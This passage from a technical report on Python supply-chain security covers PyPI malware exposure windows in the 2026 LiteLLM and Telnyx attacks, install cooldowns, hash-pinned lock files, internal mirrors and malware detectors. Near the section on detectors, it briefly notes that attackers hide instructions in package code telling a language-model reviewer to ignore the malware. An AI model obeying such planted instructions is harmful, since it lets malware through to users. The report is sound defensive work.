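Victims may be unaware of a breach, as CrowdSec was for almost four months, or may not disclose it. Data breach laws generally require a company such as Mercor to notify people whose personal information it has lost, but they do not usually require an AI developer to announce that someone has copied its weights.

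## How quickly malicious releases are caught, and what waiting gains

An attack of this kind works only if a machine installs the malicious release during its exposure window, the time between publication and removal or quarantine. In the 2026 attacks on Python packages, that window usually lasted a few hours at most. Its length depends on how soon someone notices the release and how fast PyPI reacts. Users can avoid most of the danger by refusing to install releases less than a few days old.

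### From upload to quarantine

PyPI publishes new files immediately and relies on others to report malware. It began a trial of automatic scanning in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). Any logged-in user can report a project through a form on its page, and security researchers whom PyPI trusts have a faster channel.

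Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a reported project except delete it, which is nearly impossible to undo. Now they can also quarantine it. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), a quarantined project disappears from the listing that installers read, and its owner cannot change it, but an administrator can restore it. Quarantine is stricter than the older option of yanking a release, which still lets pip install it. In the first few months, the administrators quarantined about 140 projects, and only one deserved restoring.

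PyPI's original quarantine design hid the whole project, including any clean versions, because hijacked releases of established packages were then rare. PyPI had one full-time security employee, and reports that arrived at night or on weekends waited for volunteers. PyPI therefore planned to quarantine a project automatically after enough credible reports, for example two from trusted reporters, or one from a trusted reporter and one from an ordinary user.

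Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm about the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. The malware had disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. McMahon investigated with the help of Claude, which confirmed that a fresh download from PyPI contained the malicious startup file (Willison, 2026). PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first of them 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later, which was 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload (times are rounded).

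The Telnyx package was hijacked three days after LiteLLM, and PyPI reports that trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine without an administrator's involvement. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine 1 hour 57 minutes later, so the malware was available for 3 hours 42 minutes. That is longer than for LiteLLM, perhaps because the system had to wait until enough people had reported the package.

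Both responses were fairly typical. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours (PyPI, 2025). These figures don't show how long malware was available before anyone reported it.

### Why accounts of the LiteLLM window differ

Published figures for the length of the March window differ. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) at 46. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives approximately three hours, consistent with the times in an NHS Digital alert (2026), 10:39 to 13:38 UTC.

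The longer figures differ partly because there were two malicious versions, uploaded thirteen minutes apart. If PyPI counted its 2 hours 32 minutes from the second upload, at 10:52, the quarantine came at 13:24, within a minute of the 13:25 end time in *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). If PyPI counted from the first upload, the quarantine came at 13:11.

The 40- and 46-minute figures are harder to reconcile with PyPI's timeline. They imply that PyPI quarantined LiteLLM by about 11:25, but the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, at 11:58 at the earliest. PyPI runs the server and keeps its records, so its figure is the most credible. LiteLLM also says that it and PyPI had deleted the two versions by 16:00. Counting until then gives more than five hours, but quarantine had already stopped new installations.

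These differences also explain why the download counts disagree. Willison cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer window, so both could be right. Someone checking old logs for an infection should use the widest range, from 10:39 to 13:38.

### How many installations fetched the latest version

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned is easy to reproduce. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 226,000 to 302,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 53% of the lower figure and 39% of the higher.

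The calculation assumes that LiteLLM was downloaded at the week's average rate during the attack. That is doubtful, because the attack took place on a Tuesday, when automated builds are probably busier than at weekends, but it was early morning in the United States, which probably reduced downloads. The calculation also counts every malicious download as an ordinary unpinned installation, though mirrors, scanners and people investigating the malware download packages too. The estimate is good enough to show that unpinned installations were common, but not to distinguish 40% from 50%.

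Many of these users had not installed LiteLLM directly. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases, including 1,671 that set no version limit.

### The chance of meeting a malicious release

In a simple model of exposure, a machine installs the latest version of a package *r* times a week on average, at random and independent times, and a malicious release is available for *w* weeks. The expected number of installations during that window is *rw*. The number of installations follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of none in the window is exp(−*rw*), and the probability of installing the malicious release at least once is 1 − exp(−*rw*).

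LiteLLM's window of 2.53 hours is 0.0151 weeks. At ten installations a week, *rw* is 0.151, so a machine's probability of infection is about 14%. A lab with 300 machines installing at that rate should expect about 42 infections.

At one installation a week, each machine's probability of infection drops to 1.5%, and the lab should expect four or five infections. But there is still about a 99% chance that at least one of the 300 machines is infected, and an attacker may need only one. Faster quarantine greatly reduces the number of victims, but a large organisation that always installs the latest versions can hardly count on avoiding infection altogether.

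Real installations are not independent, because they cluster in working hours and machines that share a package cache may all get the malicious file or all miss it. The installation rate must also include installations of the package as a dependency, which most users don't count.

### Waiting periods in pip and uv

A waiting period, which developers also call a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases published too recently and choose the newest one that is old enough. In the model, a wait of *d* shortens the exposure window from *w* to *w* − *d*, or to zero if *d* is longer than *w*.

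The installer uv has long accepted a fixed cutoff date through its `exclude-newer` setting. Since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025, the setting has also accepted a period such as "3 days". Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, dates pip's equivalent, `uploaded-prior-to`, to version 26.0 in January 2026. That version accepted only fixed dates, and version 26.1 added support for periods in April. Poetry, another Python installer, also has such a setting.

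A fixed date blocks all later releases, so repeating an installation months later gives the same versions, which helps someone reproducing an experiment. A period moves the cutoff forward each day, so updates still arrive after the delay.

PyPI recommends setting the waiting period once for the whole machine. For uv, the line `exclude-newer = "P3D"` goes in the user's `uv.toml` file. P3D is the standard notation for three days. For pip, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` goes in the install section of `pip.conf`. Willison tested pip's option three days after releasing version 0.31 of his package, llm. When he asked for releases at least four days old, pip installed 0.30.

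A waiting period set in one project's configuration does not protect the rest of the machine. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a single `pip install litellm` typed outside the project would bypass it. A container build does not normally read the settings in a researcher's home directory, so the build recipe needs its own. A waiting period also protects only the machines that have it, as OpenAI found in May 2026 when two employees' devices had not yet received the setting.

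Waiting periods have further gaps in research environments. When Nesbitt surveyed the tools, Conda, which many researchers use instead of pip, had only a proposal for a waiting period. Mamba, a compatible alternative, added one in August 2026. The installer also needs each file's upload time, which PyPI has supplied since 2022 but an extra package index may not. Code installed directly from Git has no upload time, and the date on a commit can be much earlier than its publication.

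Tools that propose dependency updates can also wait. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days after a new version appears before opening a pull request to update a project, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This delay does not affect what a researcher installs by hand.

### A three-day wait applied to past attacks

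GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the three-day default on a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026. Most of the malicious versions were available only briefly, so waiting could have kept them out. William Woodruff, cited by Nesbitt, found that eight of the ten attacks in an earlier sample had windows shorter than a week.

The attacks on machine learning packages show the same pattern, with some important exceptions.

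| Malicious package | Time on PyPI | What a three-day wait would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 31 and 8 minutes | The whole window |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 44 minutes | The whole window |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes | The whole window |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 3 hours 42 minutes | The whole window |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 12 hours 24 minutes | The whole window |
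| torchtriton | About 5 days | The first 3 days |
| gptplus and claudeai-eng | About a year | The first 3 days |
| fabrice | From 2021 to 2024 | The first 3 days |

The wait would have blocked LiteLLM 1.107.0 only for people who installed it from PyPI. Its container images, which pip's settings don't affect, were available for up to 2 hours 34 minutes, according to the times in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

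For torchtriton, the wait would still have left users exposed for about two days. In the model, someone who installed the nightly build once a week would have had a 25% chance of infection instead of 51%. At ten installations a week, the chance would still have been 94%. People who install nightly builds want each day's new code, so they are the least likely to accept a delay.

Waiting to install a new release helps when someone finds the malware soon after publication. This usually happens with popular libraries because many people and scanners look at them, but a lookalike package with few users can go unnoticed for years. Waiting three days, or even a month, would have done almost nothing against fabrice, a package that imitated the name of the fabric library and stole Amazon cloud keys.

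Success rates from past attacks probably overstate how well waiting works, because researchers can study only malware that somebody has found, and the best-known cases disrupted many users at once. If waiting becomes common, attackers will also have more reason to keep their code inactive for the first week. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, but a scanner that reads the code may find one before it activates.

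### Late security fixes

A waiting period delays repairs as well as malware. If a new release fixes a flaw that criminals already exploit, waiting three days to install it leaves the machine vulnerable for three more days.

Dependabot avoids most of this problem by proposing security updates immediately. With pip and uv, users have to make an exception to the waiting period manually. PyPI suggests setting pip's period to zero days for the one command that installs the fix, and naming the exact version that contains it. uv can also set a different cutoff for a single package. Users must know that a fix exists before they can make an exception, so PyPI advises combining a waiting period with a tool that reports known vulnerabilities. Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a security warning.

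For most research machines, the protection gained by waiting to install new releases seems to outweigh the risk of delaying security fixes. A flaw in a library is usually dangerous only if an attacker can send data to the program that uses it, and a training job seldom accepts requests from the internet. A credential stealer needs no such access once the researcher has installed it. A public server such as a LiteLLM proxy is more exposed to library flaws, so its operators should expect to install security fixes without waiting more often.

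### What happens if everyone waits

Paterson mainly objects that waiting periods depend on other people installing new releases first. Those people "serve as unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and everyone else learns of the malware from their infections. If nobody installed a release for three days, its malware might stay unnoticed for three days and then reach everyone.

The LiteLLM case supports this objection, since McMahon found the malware only because it disrupted his machine. However, a mistake in the malware caused the disruption. Without that mistake, it would have stolen the same credentials quietly, so infected users can't be relied on to notice malware in any case.

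Scanners and security researchers can detect a malicious release without anyone first falling victim to it. Trusted reporters got Telnyx quarantined, and SafeDep's scanner flagged the two Agent Framework releases after 22 and 4 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's scanner blocked the March LiteLLM versions for its customers within seconds. If more people waited, scanners would have days instead of minutes or hours to find a malicious release before it reached most users. The objection is therefore strongest for malware that scanners cannot recognise.

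Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which PyPI itself held every release for a few days before distributing it. This would protect even people who have never heard of waiting periods. Debian has long done something similar, holding packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing distribution. PyPI could also notify the maintainers as soon as a release entered the queue. This could be very effective, because in most hijackings the maintainers did not know that a release was coming. Microsoft's developers, for example, would have learned of Agent Framework 1.26.1 before anyone could install it.

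A queue would delay every publisher, and PyPI would have to decide which security fixes could skip it. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review. In a smaller experiment for the language Ruby, the gem.coop server offers an address that holds back new packages for 48 hours, so users can choose the delay without changing their installer's settings.

### Detectors when almost every package is harmless

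The more people wait, the more their safety depends on automatic detection. Malicious packages are rare among thousands of harmless ones, so even a tiny false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

Montaruli and colleagues trained a machine learning classifier to recognise malicious packages from their code without running it. They tuned it to flag no more than about one harmless package in a thousand, then ran it on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised an average of 2.18 false alarms per day.

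The detector checked about 2,485 packages a day and correctly flagged one in a thousand as malicious. A little over half of its alarms were correct. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would have given PyPI's staff about 25 false alarms a day to check for the same two or three discoveries. The daily counts don't show how many malicious packages the detector missed.

A company can accept a higher false-alarm rate because it watches fewer packages. With the detector set to a rate of 10%, a multinational software company monitored 1,596 packages that it used and had to review only 1.24 false alarms a day.

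Attackers can also disguise their code. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, for instance by encoding addresses or calling functions in unusual ways, and got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training their own detector on such examples made it 2.5 times as robust. The retrained detector found six more disguised packages than the original among 122,398 packages collected over 80 days, but missed two undisguised ones that the original had caught.

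Toda and Mori's CHASE examines packages using several language model agents alongside conventional analysis tools. In their test on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, it detected 98.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged two harmless ones (0.08%).

In that test, where one package in six was malicious, more than 99% of the alarms were correct. If only one in a thousand were malicious, as Montaruli and colleagues' results suggest for PyPI, about 55% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. That figure is uncertain because the test produced only two false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely. The actual rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and then only about a quarter of alarms would be correct. CHASE took a median of 4.5 minutes per package, which is slow for a scanner but short compared with a three-day wait.

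Language models have other weaknesses as reviewers. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* reports that they make mistakes on files too long to read at once, that their answers vary between runs, and that attackers can hide instructions in the code telling the model to ignore the malware. Semgrep, which sells security tools, concludes that people still have to check the results.

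Detection shortens the exposure window only if PyPI acts on it. Sonatype's scanner may have recognised the LiteLLM malware within seconds, but the release stayed on PyPI for two and a half hours. If PyPI quarantined every package that a single scanner flagged, it would take harmless projects offline every day. Requiring several trusted reports avoids most of these mistakes but somewhat delays quarantine. A waiting period before installing new releases makes that delay much less dangerous for users.

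### Closing old releases

PyPI also stopped maintainers from adding files to old releases in July 2026. A release can contain several files, such as wheels for different systems, and maintainers could previously add new ones years later. Someone with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious wheel to an old, trusted version. People who had pinned that version number, but not the hashes of its files, might have installed it.

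PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. The idea dates from January 2024 but stalled because some projects add files to existing releases to support new versions of Python. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived it. The forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* reports that 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after a release in roughly the past year. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so to support Python 3.14. Such projects now have to publish a new version instead.

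PyPI knows of no attack that used this route, and the rule would not have stopped any of the 2026 hijackings, because they all used new version numbers. The rule also leaves each new release open for two weeks. PyPI warns users not to rely on it yet, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

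## Version pinning, hashes and lock files

A waiting period only limits which releases an installer can choose. A researcher can also record the exact release to install, or even the exact file. The installer then ignores newer releases, malicious or not, until someone changes the record.

### Three ways to ask for a package

A requirements file can list LiteLLM as `litellm`, without a version number. If the environment already has LiteLLM, pip normally keeps the installed version. In a new environment, pip installs the newest release, which was malware during the March 2026 attack.

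The line `litellm==1.82.6` pins litellm to the version before the malicious releases. If no index offers that version, pip stops with an error. But pip accepts any file with the right name and version from any index it searches.

Adding a hash ties the line to one particular file. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives the form `litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:`, followed by the hash. The hash is a 64-character string that anyone can compute from the file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make another file with the same hash. pip computes the hash of the file it downloaded and refuses to install the file if that hash doesn't match the one in the line.

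### When pip refuses to install

A single hash in the requirements file switches pip to hash-checking mode for the whole installation, according to pip's *Secure installs*. Every package, including dependencies, then needs an exact version and at least one hash. If LiteLLM requires a package that the file leaves out, pip stops instead of fetching it, because one unchecked package is enough for an attack.

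pip accepts SHA-256 and stronger algorithms but not MD5 or SHA-1, for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. PyPI also puts a hash in each download link. pip uses that hash to detect damaged downloads but still demands one in the requirements file, since someone able to replace a file on the server could replace the hash in the link too.

uv is more lenient by default. According to its source code on docs.rs, it checks the hashes that are present and ignores missing ones unless the user adds `--require-hashes`. If someone accidentally deletes one hash while editing a requirements file, pip will refuse the file, but uv will install everything and leave one package unchecked. Since version 26.2, pip users can choose the same behaviour with `--no-require-hashes`.

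*Use “pip install” safely* recommends two further options. With `--no-deps`, pip installs only the packages the file lists. With `--only-binary :all:`, it doesn't use source distributions, so no build code runs.

### Why the output of pip freeze is not a lock file

Many researchers record an environment with `pip freeze`, which prints every installed package and its version. That list is much better than bare package names because it also covers transitive dependencies. But as PyPI points out, the list isn't a lock file, because it has no hashes. It also doesn't record which index an ordinary package came from.

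PyPI recommends `uv lock`, Pipenv, or `pip-compile` with the `--generate-hashes` option for making a real lock file. Such files are impractical to write by hand. When Willison (2026) ran pip's new `pip lock` command on just two packages, Datasette and LLM, it produced a 519-line file.

For years each of these tools had its own format. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) defines a common one, pylock.toml, which the Python community accepted as a standard on 31 March 2025. A pylock.toml file must include at least one hash for each package file, and can also record the package file's web address and upload time. The installer only selects the entries that fit the machine, without working out any dependencies, so a person can read pylock.toml and see what the installer will use.

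Support for pylock.toml is still uneven. As of May 2026, three tools could write it (uv, PDM and, experimentally, pip), according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to create a pylock.toml lockfile*. A lock file made by pip covers only the operating system and Python version pip was running on. Since version 26.1, pip has also been able to install from pylock.toml files, but the *Announcement* of that version by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip, says the feature may change a great deal or disappear. Pipenv also reads pylock.toml, and uses that file instead of its own lock file if a project has both, according to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*. A lab that already uses uv or PDM can keep that tool's own format for now and export pylock.toml for people who need it.

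### What each level would have stopped

The table applies the three levels to the attacks on torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM. In each case, the assumed record covers the attacked package itself and was made from a clean release before the attack. The first column covers a researcher who repeats the installation in an environment that already contains the clean version.

| Requirement | Existing environment | New environment | Upgrade during the exposure window |
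|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | Stops all three | Stops none | Stops none |
| Exact version | Stops all three | Stops Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but not torchtriton | Stops none |
| Exact version and hash | Stops all three | Stops all three | Stops none |

Bare names do well in the first column only because pip does not replace a working package by default. But it may upgrade LiteLLM if the researcher adds another package that needs a newer version of it.

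Pinning an exact version does not protect against the torchtriton attack, because the attacker apparently copied the version number that PyTorch's nightly build required. Pinning was enough for the two hijacked libraries, because the attackers published under new version numbers. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports that the people exposed to LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI in October were those who had installed it without pinning a version.

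### Locking at the wrong moment

The last column contains no successes because a hash, like an image digest, proves only that a file matches the one somebody recorded. A lock file made during an exposure window contains the malware's hash, so every later installation passes the check.

Someone who updated a lock file on the evening of 4 December 2024 would have recorded Ultralytics 8.3.41, which contained the miner. If they learned of the problem the next day and upgraded at once, they could have recorded 8.3.42, which also contained it. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that a third malicious version, 8.3.45, appeared at 01:41 UTC on 7 December and stayed up for about eight hours.

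PyPI's quarantine may not protect a lab whose lock file already lists a malicious version. PyPI removes quarantined projects from its package listing, but an installer can skip that listing if the lock file contains the URL of each package file. The installation then fails only if the server has stopped delivering the file and no local cache has a copy. After an attack, a lab should therefore search its lock files for the malicious versions.

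Going back to an older, clean lock file doesn't clean an infected machine. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to reinstall version 1.106.2, probably because pip is a Python program and this malware ran whenever Python started.

Even so, a lock file gives an attacker far fewer chances. In the earlier example of 300 machines that each install the latest LiteLLM once a week, at least one was almost certain to install the malicious release. If the machines instead share a lock file that one person updates at a random time every four weeks, the chance that an update falls within the 2.5-hour window is 2.5 in 672, or about 0.4%. But an update that does fall within the window could reach all 300 machines.

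Using a waiting period when updating the lock file removes most of the remaining risk. Since version 26.2, pip has also applied the waiting period to packages from a pylock.toml file, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of that release. This helps if a colleague made the lock file without a waiting period.

The pylock.toml standard also has a field for the identity of each package's publisher, taken from the package's attestations. A reviewer comparing the old and new lock files could notice that this identity was missing from the new one, as it would have been for Ultralytics 8.3.45.

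### Nightly builds and GPU-specific files

Locking works best for a web application built from ordinary PyPI packages. Several of its assumptions fail in machine learning environments, beginning with the assumption that files will remain available. Projects delete old nightly builds, and a lock file that refers to a deleted build can't be used to reinstall it.

The remedy is to save the files with `pip download` as soon as a build works and keep them with their hashes. This helps someone who needs one particular nightly build for a few months, but it does little for someone who wants a new build every day, because each daily upgrade needs a new hash.

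PyTorch has different builds for different CUDA versions, and each build has its own hash. pip allows several hashes for one package, so a requirements file can cover different operating systems or processors. But a user who collects hashes by running pip with `--require-hashes` gets only the hash of the file that pip prefers on that machine. The user has to add the others with `pip hash`.

A lock file can limit an entry to a particular operating system, processor type or Python version. *PEP 751* has no such condition for the graphics card, but it does allow named options, so a project could in principle offer "cpu" and "cuda" versions in one file. According to the forum thread *Help me shake out pip-lock*, uv can't yet export that kind of file because its export gives each package a single version. Making one lock file for each type of hardware is simpler, and the standard allows it, with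 names such as pylock.cpu.toml and pylock.cuda.toml.

### Code that a lock file does not cover

When a researcher compiles a GPU extension from a source distribution, pip checks the hash of the source archive. The compiled result depends on the compiler, the CUDA version and the PyTorch build on the machine, and nothing checks its hash. If pip later reuses the compiled package from its cache, it again verifies only the source hash. A lab can close this gap by compiling the extension once on a clean machine, distributing the resulting wheel and recording that file's hash. This also saves everyone else the compile time, which can be hours for some extensions.

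When pip builds a package from source, it creates a temporary environment and installs the build tools the package lists, usually including setuptools. These tools run code with the researcher's permissions but don't appear in a list of the packages in the finished environment. A hijacked release of setuptools could therefore get into a build even if every line of the requirements file has a hash.

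pip's remedy is the `--build-constraint` option, added in version 25.3, which limits the versions of build tools. *whats new in pip 26.0* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid a new build tool that breaks a package, but it keeps out a malicious one just as well. Some users had been doing this with an ordinary constraints file, usually through the environment variable `PIP_CONSTRAINT`. Since version 26.2, pip ignores that file when it sets up build environments. A lab that relied on it has to set `PIP_BUILD_CONSTRAINT` as well, or its build tools are no longer pinned.

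Some build scripts download more files. FlashAttention's script has long checked GitHub for a prebuilt wheel that matches the machine, and compiled the code only if it found none. The hash in the requirements file covers the script but not the downloaded wheel. A researcher installing FlashAttention can skip the script by listing the wheel's URL and hash in the requirements file. For other packages, building without network access will at least reveal that a script tries to download something.

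Installation commands in older research repositories can cause the same problem. pip's documentation warns against running `python setup.py install`, which fetches any missing dependency without checking it. It is safer to install the dependencies from the locked list first and then run `python -m pip install --no-deps .`.

Code from Git has no package file to hash, so pip's hash-checking mode and uv's strict mode both reject Git addresses. A researcher can instead request an exact commit, whose identifier is a hash of the code and its history. *PEP 751* requires lock files to record this identifier and forbids installers from using the branch name instead. To combine Git code with hash checking in pip, the researcher can build a wheel from that commit and record the wheel's hash. The `--no-require-hashes` option is quicker, but pip then no longer reports an error if another package in the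 requirements file lacks a hash.

### Pinning only the direct dependencies

In a survey of 17 experts and 134 developers, pinning ranked among the top three safeguards for usefulness relative to cost. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites this survey but argues that the usual way of pinning hardly helps, because most developers pin only their direct dependencies.

One study tested the effect of pinning on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. For each project, it reconstructed what npm would have installed on five dates over a year, first with the project's real requirements and then with every direct dependency pinned. It counted the floating dependencies, whose requirements let newer versions in automatically, because a malicious update could arrive through any of them.

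Pinning reduced the average number of floating dependencies from 432 to 428, or about 1%. Small projects benefited more. In He and colleagues' statistical model, the change in the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies is roughly −0.519 + 0.084 ln *n*, where *n* is the total number of dependencies. That is about 28% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 10 dependencies and 12% fewer for one with 100. The benefit disappears at 498 dependencies, and above that, pinning slightly increases the number of floating dependencies. About a quarter of the repositories were that large.

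The harmful effect arises because npm can install several versions of the same package side by side. If one dependency needs exactly version 1.0 of a package and another needs 1.2, npm installs both, and each may bring in further packages with floating versions. This can't happen in Python, which allows only one version of a package per environment. He et al. expect pinning direct dependencies to bring a marginal benefit in systems that allow only one version, but also to cause more conflicts that make installation fail.

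The main argument does apply to Python. A researcher who pinned DSPy to an exact version in March 2026 could still have installed the malicious LiteLLM as a dependency.

The paper by He and colleagues has a title that is stronger than its advice. It recommends that anyone building an application save a lock file of the whole dependency tree with the code, as 44% of the GitHub repositories did. Its count treats every floating dependency as equally likely to be attacked, but an attacker who wants many victims will choose a popular one. Pinning LiteLLM alone closes only one opening out of hundreds, but in 2026 it would have been one of the most useful to close.

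A lock file protects only the project that uses it, because npm and pip ignore the lock files of a project's dependencies. In a simulation by He et al., the average reach of an attack on a major npm package fell by 30% when the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned and reviewed all their direct dependencies. The average reach would fall by 76% if npm also let those packages pass complete locks on to their users. Both figures assume that the maintainers recognise every malicious update immediately, which is very optimistic.

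### Missed security fixes

Pinning also stops projects from receiving fixes. In the same experiment, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70 per project (27%), and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose by 47%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because He and colleagues pinned each package to the oldest version the project accepted, while most people would pin the current one. They also assumed that nobody updated a pin for the whole year.

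Unlike the pins in this experiment, a lock file also freezes transitive dependencies, so fixes for those are delayed too until someone updates the file. Lock files are not designed for changing one package at a time or for reviewing what changed. Updating regularly, perhaps monthly, and using a tool that reports known vulnerabilities between updates limits the delay. Changing the lock file behind a published result could change the result, so a research group can keep that file for reproducing the experiment, ideally on a machine without credentials, and use a newer one for daily work.

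## Internal mirrors and package allowlists

Lock files and waiting periods are set for each project or machine, so they offer no protection where someone forgot to set them. An organisation can apply the same rules to everyone by running its own package server, often called an internal mirror, and making every installation go through it. It can then use that server to hold back new releases, block a malicious one, and look up who installed it.

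### How a request passes through the server

A lab can configure pip and uv on every machine to use its internal server as their only index. A firewall also has to block direct connections to PyPI, because otherwise anyone can override the setting with one command-line option. PyPI delivers package files from a separate address, and the firewall has to block that too, since a lock file made elsewhere may link straight to it.

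The server first looks in its own store. If a colleague has already installed the package and it still meets the lab's rules, the server sends the stored copy. Otherwise, it gets the package's details from PyPI and applies the rules. It compares the upload time with the lab's waiting period, and the name and version with lists of known malware. It also checks the licence, which has little to do with security but may forbid the lab's planned use of the code. It can also check provenance, meaning whether the release has an attestation from the repository and workflow that produced earlier releases.

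Ideally, the server omits rejected releases from the listing it gives pip, so that pip picks the newest acceptable one. If the server lists a rejected release and then refuses to deliver it, the installation stops with an error.

A reviewer may check any package that is new to the lab, looking at the spelling of its name, who publishes it, and whether the paper links to it. The package's dependencies need the same checks, and there can be many of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), gives the example of express, a JavaScript library for web servers, which comes to 68 packages with its dependencies. Once the reviewer approves the package, everyone at the lab can install it.

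Finally, the server records the user, machine, version, hash and time of each download. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March 2026, the lab can search this log for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and quickly get a list of machines to isolate. This record matters because, as Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* explains, someone has to delete a malicious package from developers' machines, from the package cache and from any product that used it. The log misses some installs, because a machine that reinstalls a package from pip's local cache never contacts the server.

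### Caches, filtered mirrors and strict allowlists

A plain cache passes on whatever users request and keeps a copy. It saves bandwidth and keeps working when PyPI is down. A filtered mirror offers all public packages except those that break a rule, such as a minimum age. A strict allowlist serves only packages that someone has approved.

The Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven, a system for analysing sensitive data, has used both approaches. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) sorts projects into tiers by the sensitivity of their data. Projects in Tiers 0 and 1 install packages directly from the internet. For Tier 2, the paper recommends a full mirror, possibly with a short delay before new versions appear. In Tier 3, according to Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists*, the server blocks any package not named in a plain text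 file. An administrator also has to add every dependency to the file.

Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* also distinguishes proxies, which fetch an approved package when someone requests it, from mirrors, which copy packages in advance. The choice affects speed and storage, but either kind of server can be strict or permissive.

The table applies these designs to three earlier attacks. The filtered mirror's only rule is a three-day wait. The allowlists have no wait and already include the genuine packages the lab uses.

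| Attack | Plain cache | Filtered mirror | Allowlist of names | Allowlist of exact files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake torchtriton on PyPI | No protection | Blocks the first three of about five days | No protection, because the name is approved | Blocks it |
| gptplus, a fake client for OpenAI's models | No protection | Blocks the first three days of about a year | Blocks it unless a reviewer approves it | Blocks it unless a reviewer approves it |
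| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | No protection | Blocks it | No protection, because the name is approved | Blocks it unless someone approves it during the exposure window |

Delaying new versions helps against malware in popular packages, where somebody soon notices it, while an allowlist of names keeps out obscure packages that nobody at the lab needs. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, recommends both holding back new versions for 24 to 72 hours and requiring one-time approval for each new dependency. Even a 24-hour delay would have been enough to block the hijacked releases of Ultralytics, LiteLLM, Telnyx and Agent Framework.

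None of these designs would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models, because users downloaded them from Hugging Face without using pip.

### When the server merges public and private packages

Package servers commonly combine several sources behind one address, such as the lab's private packages and a copy of PyPI. This follows the pip maintainers' advice to give pip a single index that contains everything. But a server that pools the versions from both sources recreates dependency confusion. The first-index rule in uv doesn't prevent this, because the server provides the private and public versions in the same index.

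The server therefore has to keep private and public packages apart, either by giving private packages priority or by never looking up their names on PyPI. Sonatype, which makes the package server Nexus Repository, calls using such a server best practice but presents an additional product as the protection against dependency confusion. A lab can test its own server by asking an administrator to place a harmless package in the public source, with the same name as a private package but a higher version number, and checking which one pip installs.

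### Removed packages that a mirror still serves

ENISA recommends a caching server partly because it keeps packages that the public index has removed, so builds can continue. This helps when an author deletes a library, but it also means the server can keep supplying malware that PyPI has quarantined.

Malicious packages are common on some public mirrors. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many on mirrors in several countries. It explains that mirrors copy PyPI periodically, and that some copying tools, including Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identified more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions, on the major mirrors. Four Chinese mirrors (Tsinghua, Tencent, Douban and BFSU) held over 1,000 each, while the Aliyun and Huawei mirrors held only a few. Tsinghua and Tencent confirmed the finding and removed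 the packages. The large differences suggest that the number of malicious packages on a mirror depends mainly on how its operator runs it.

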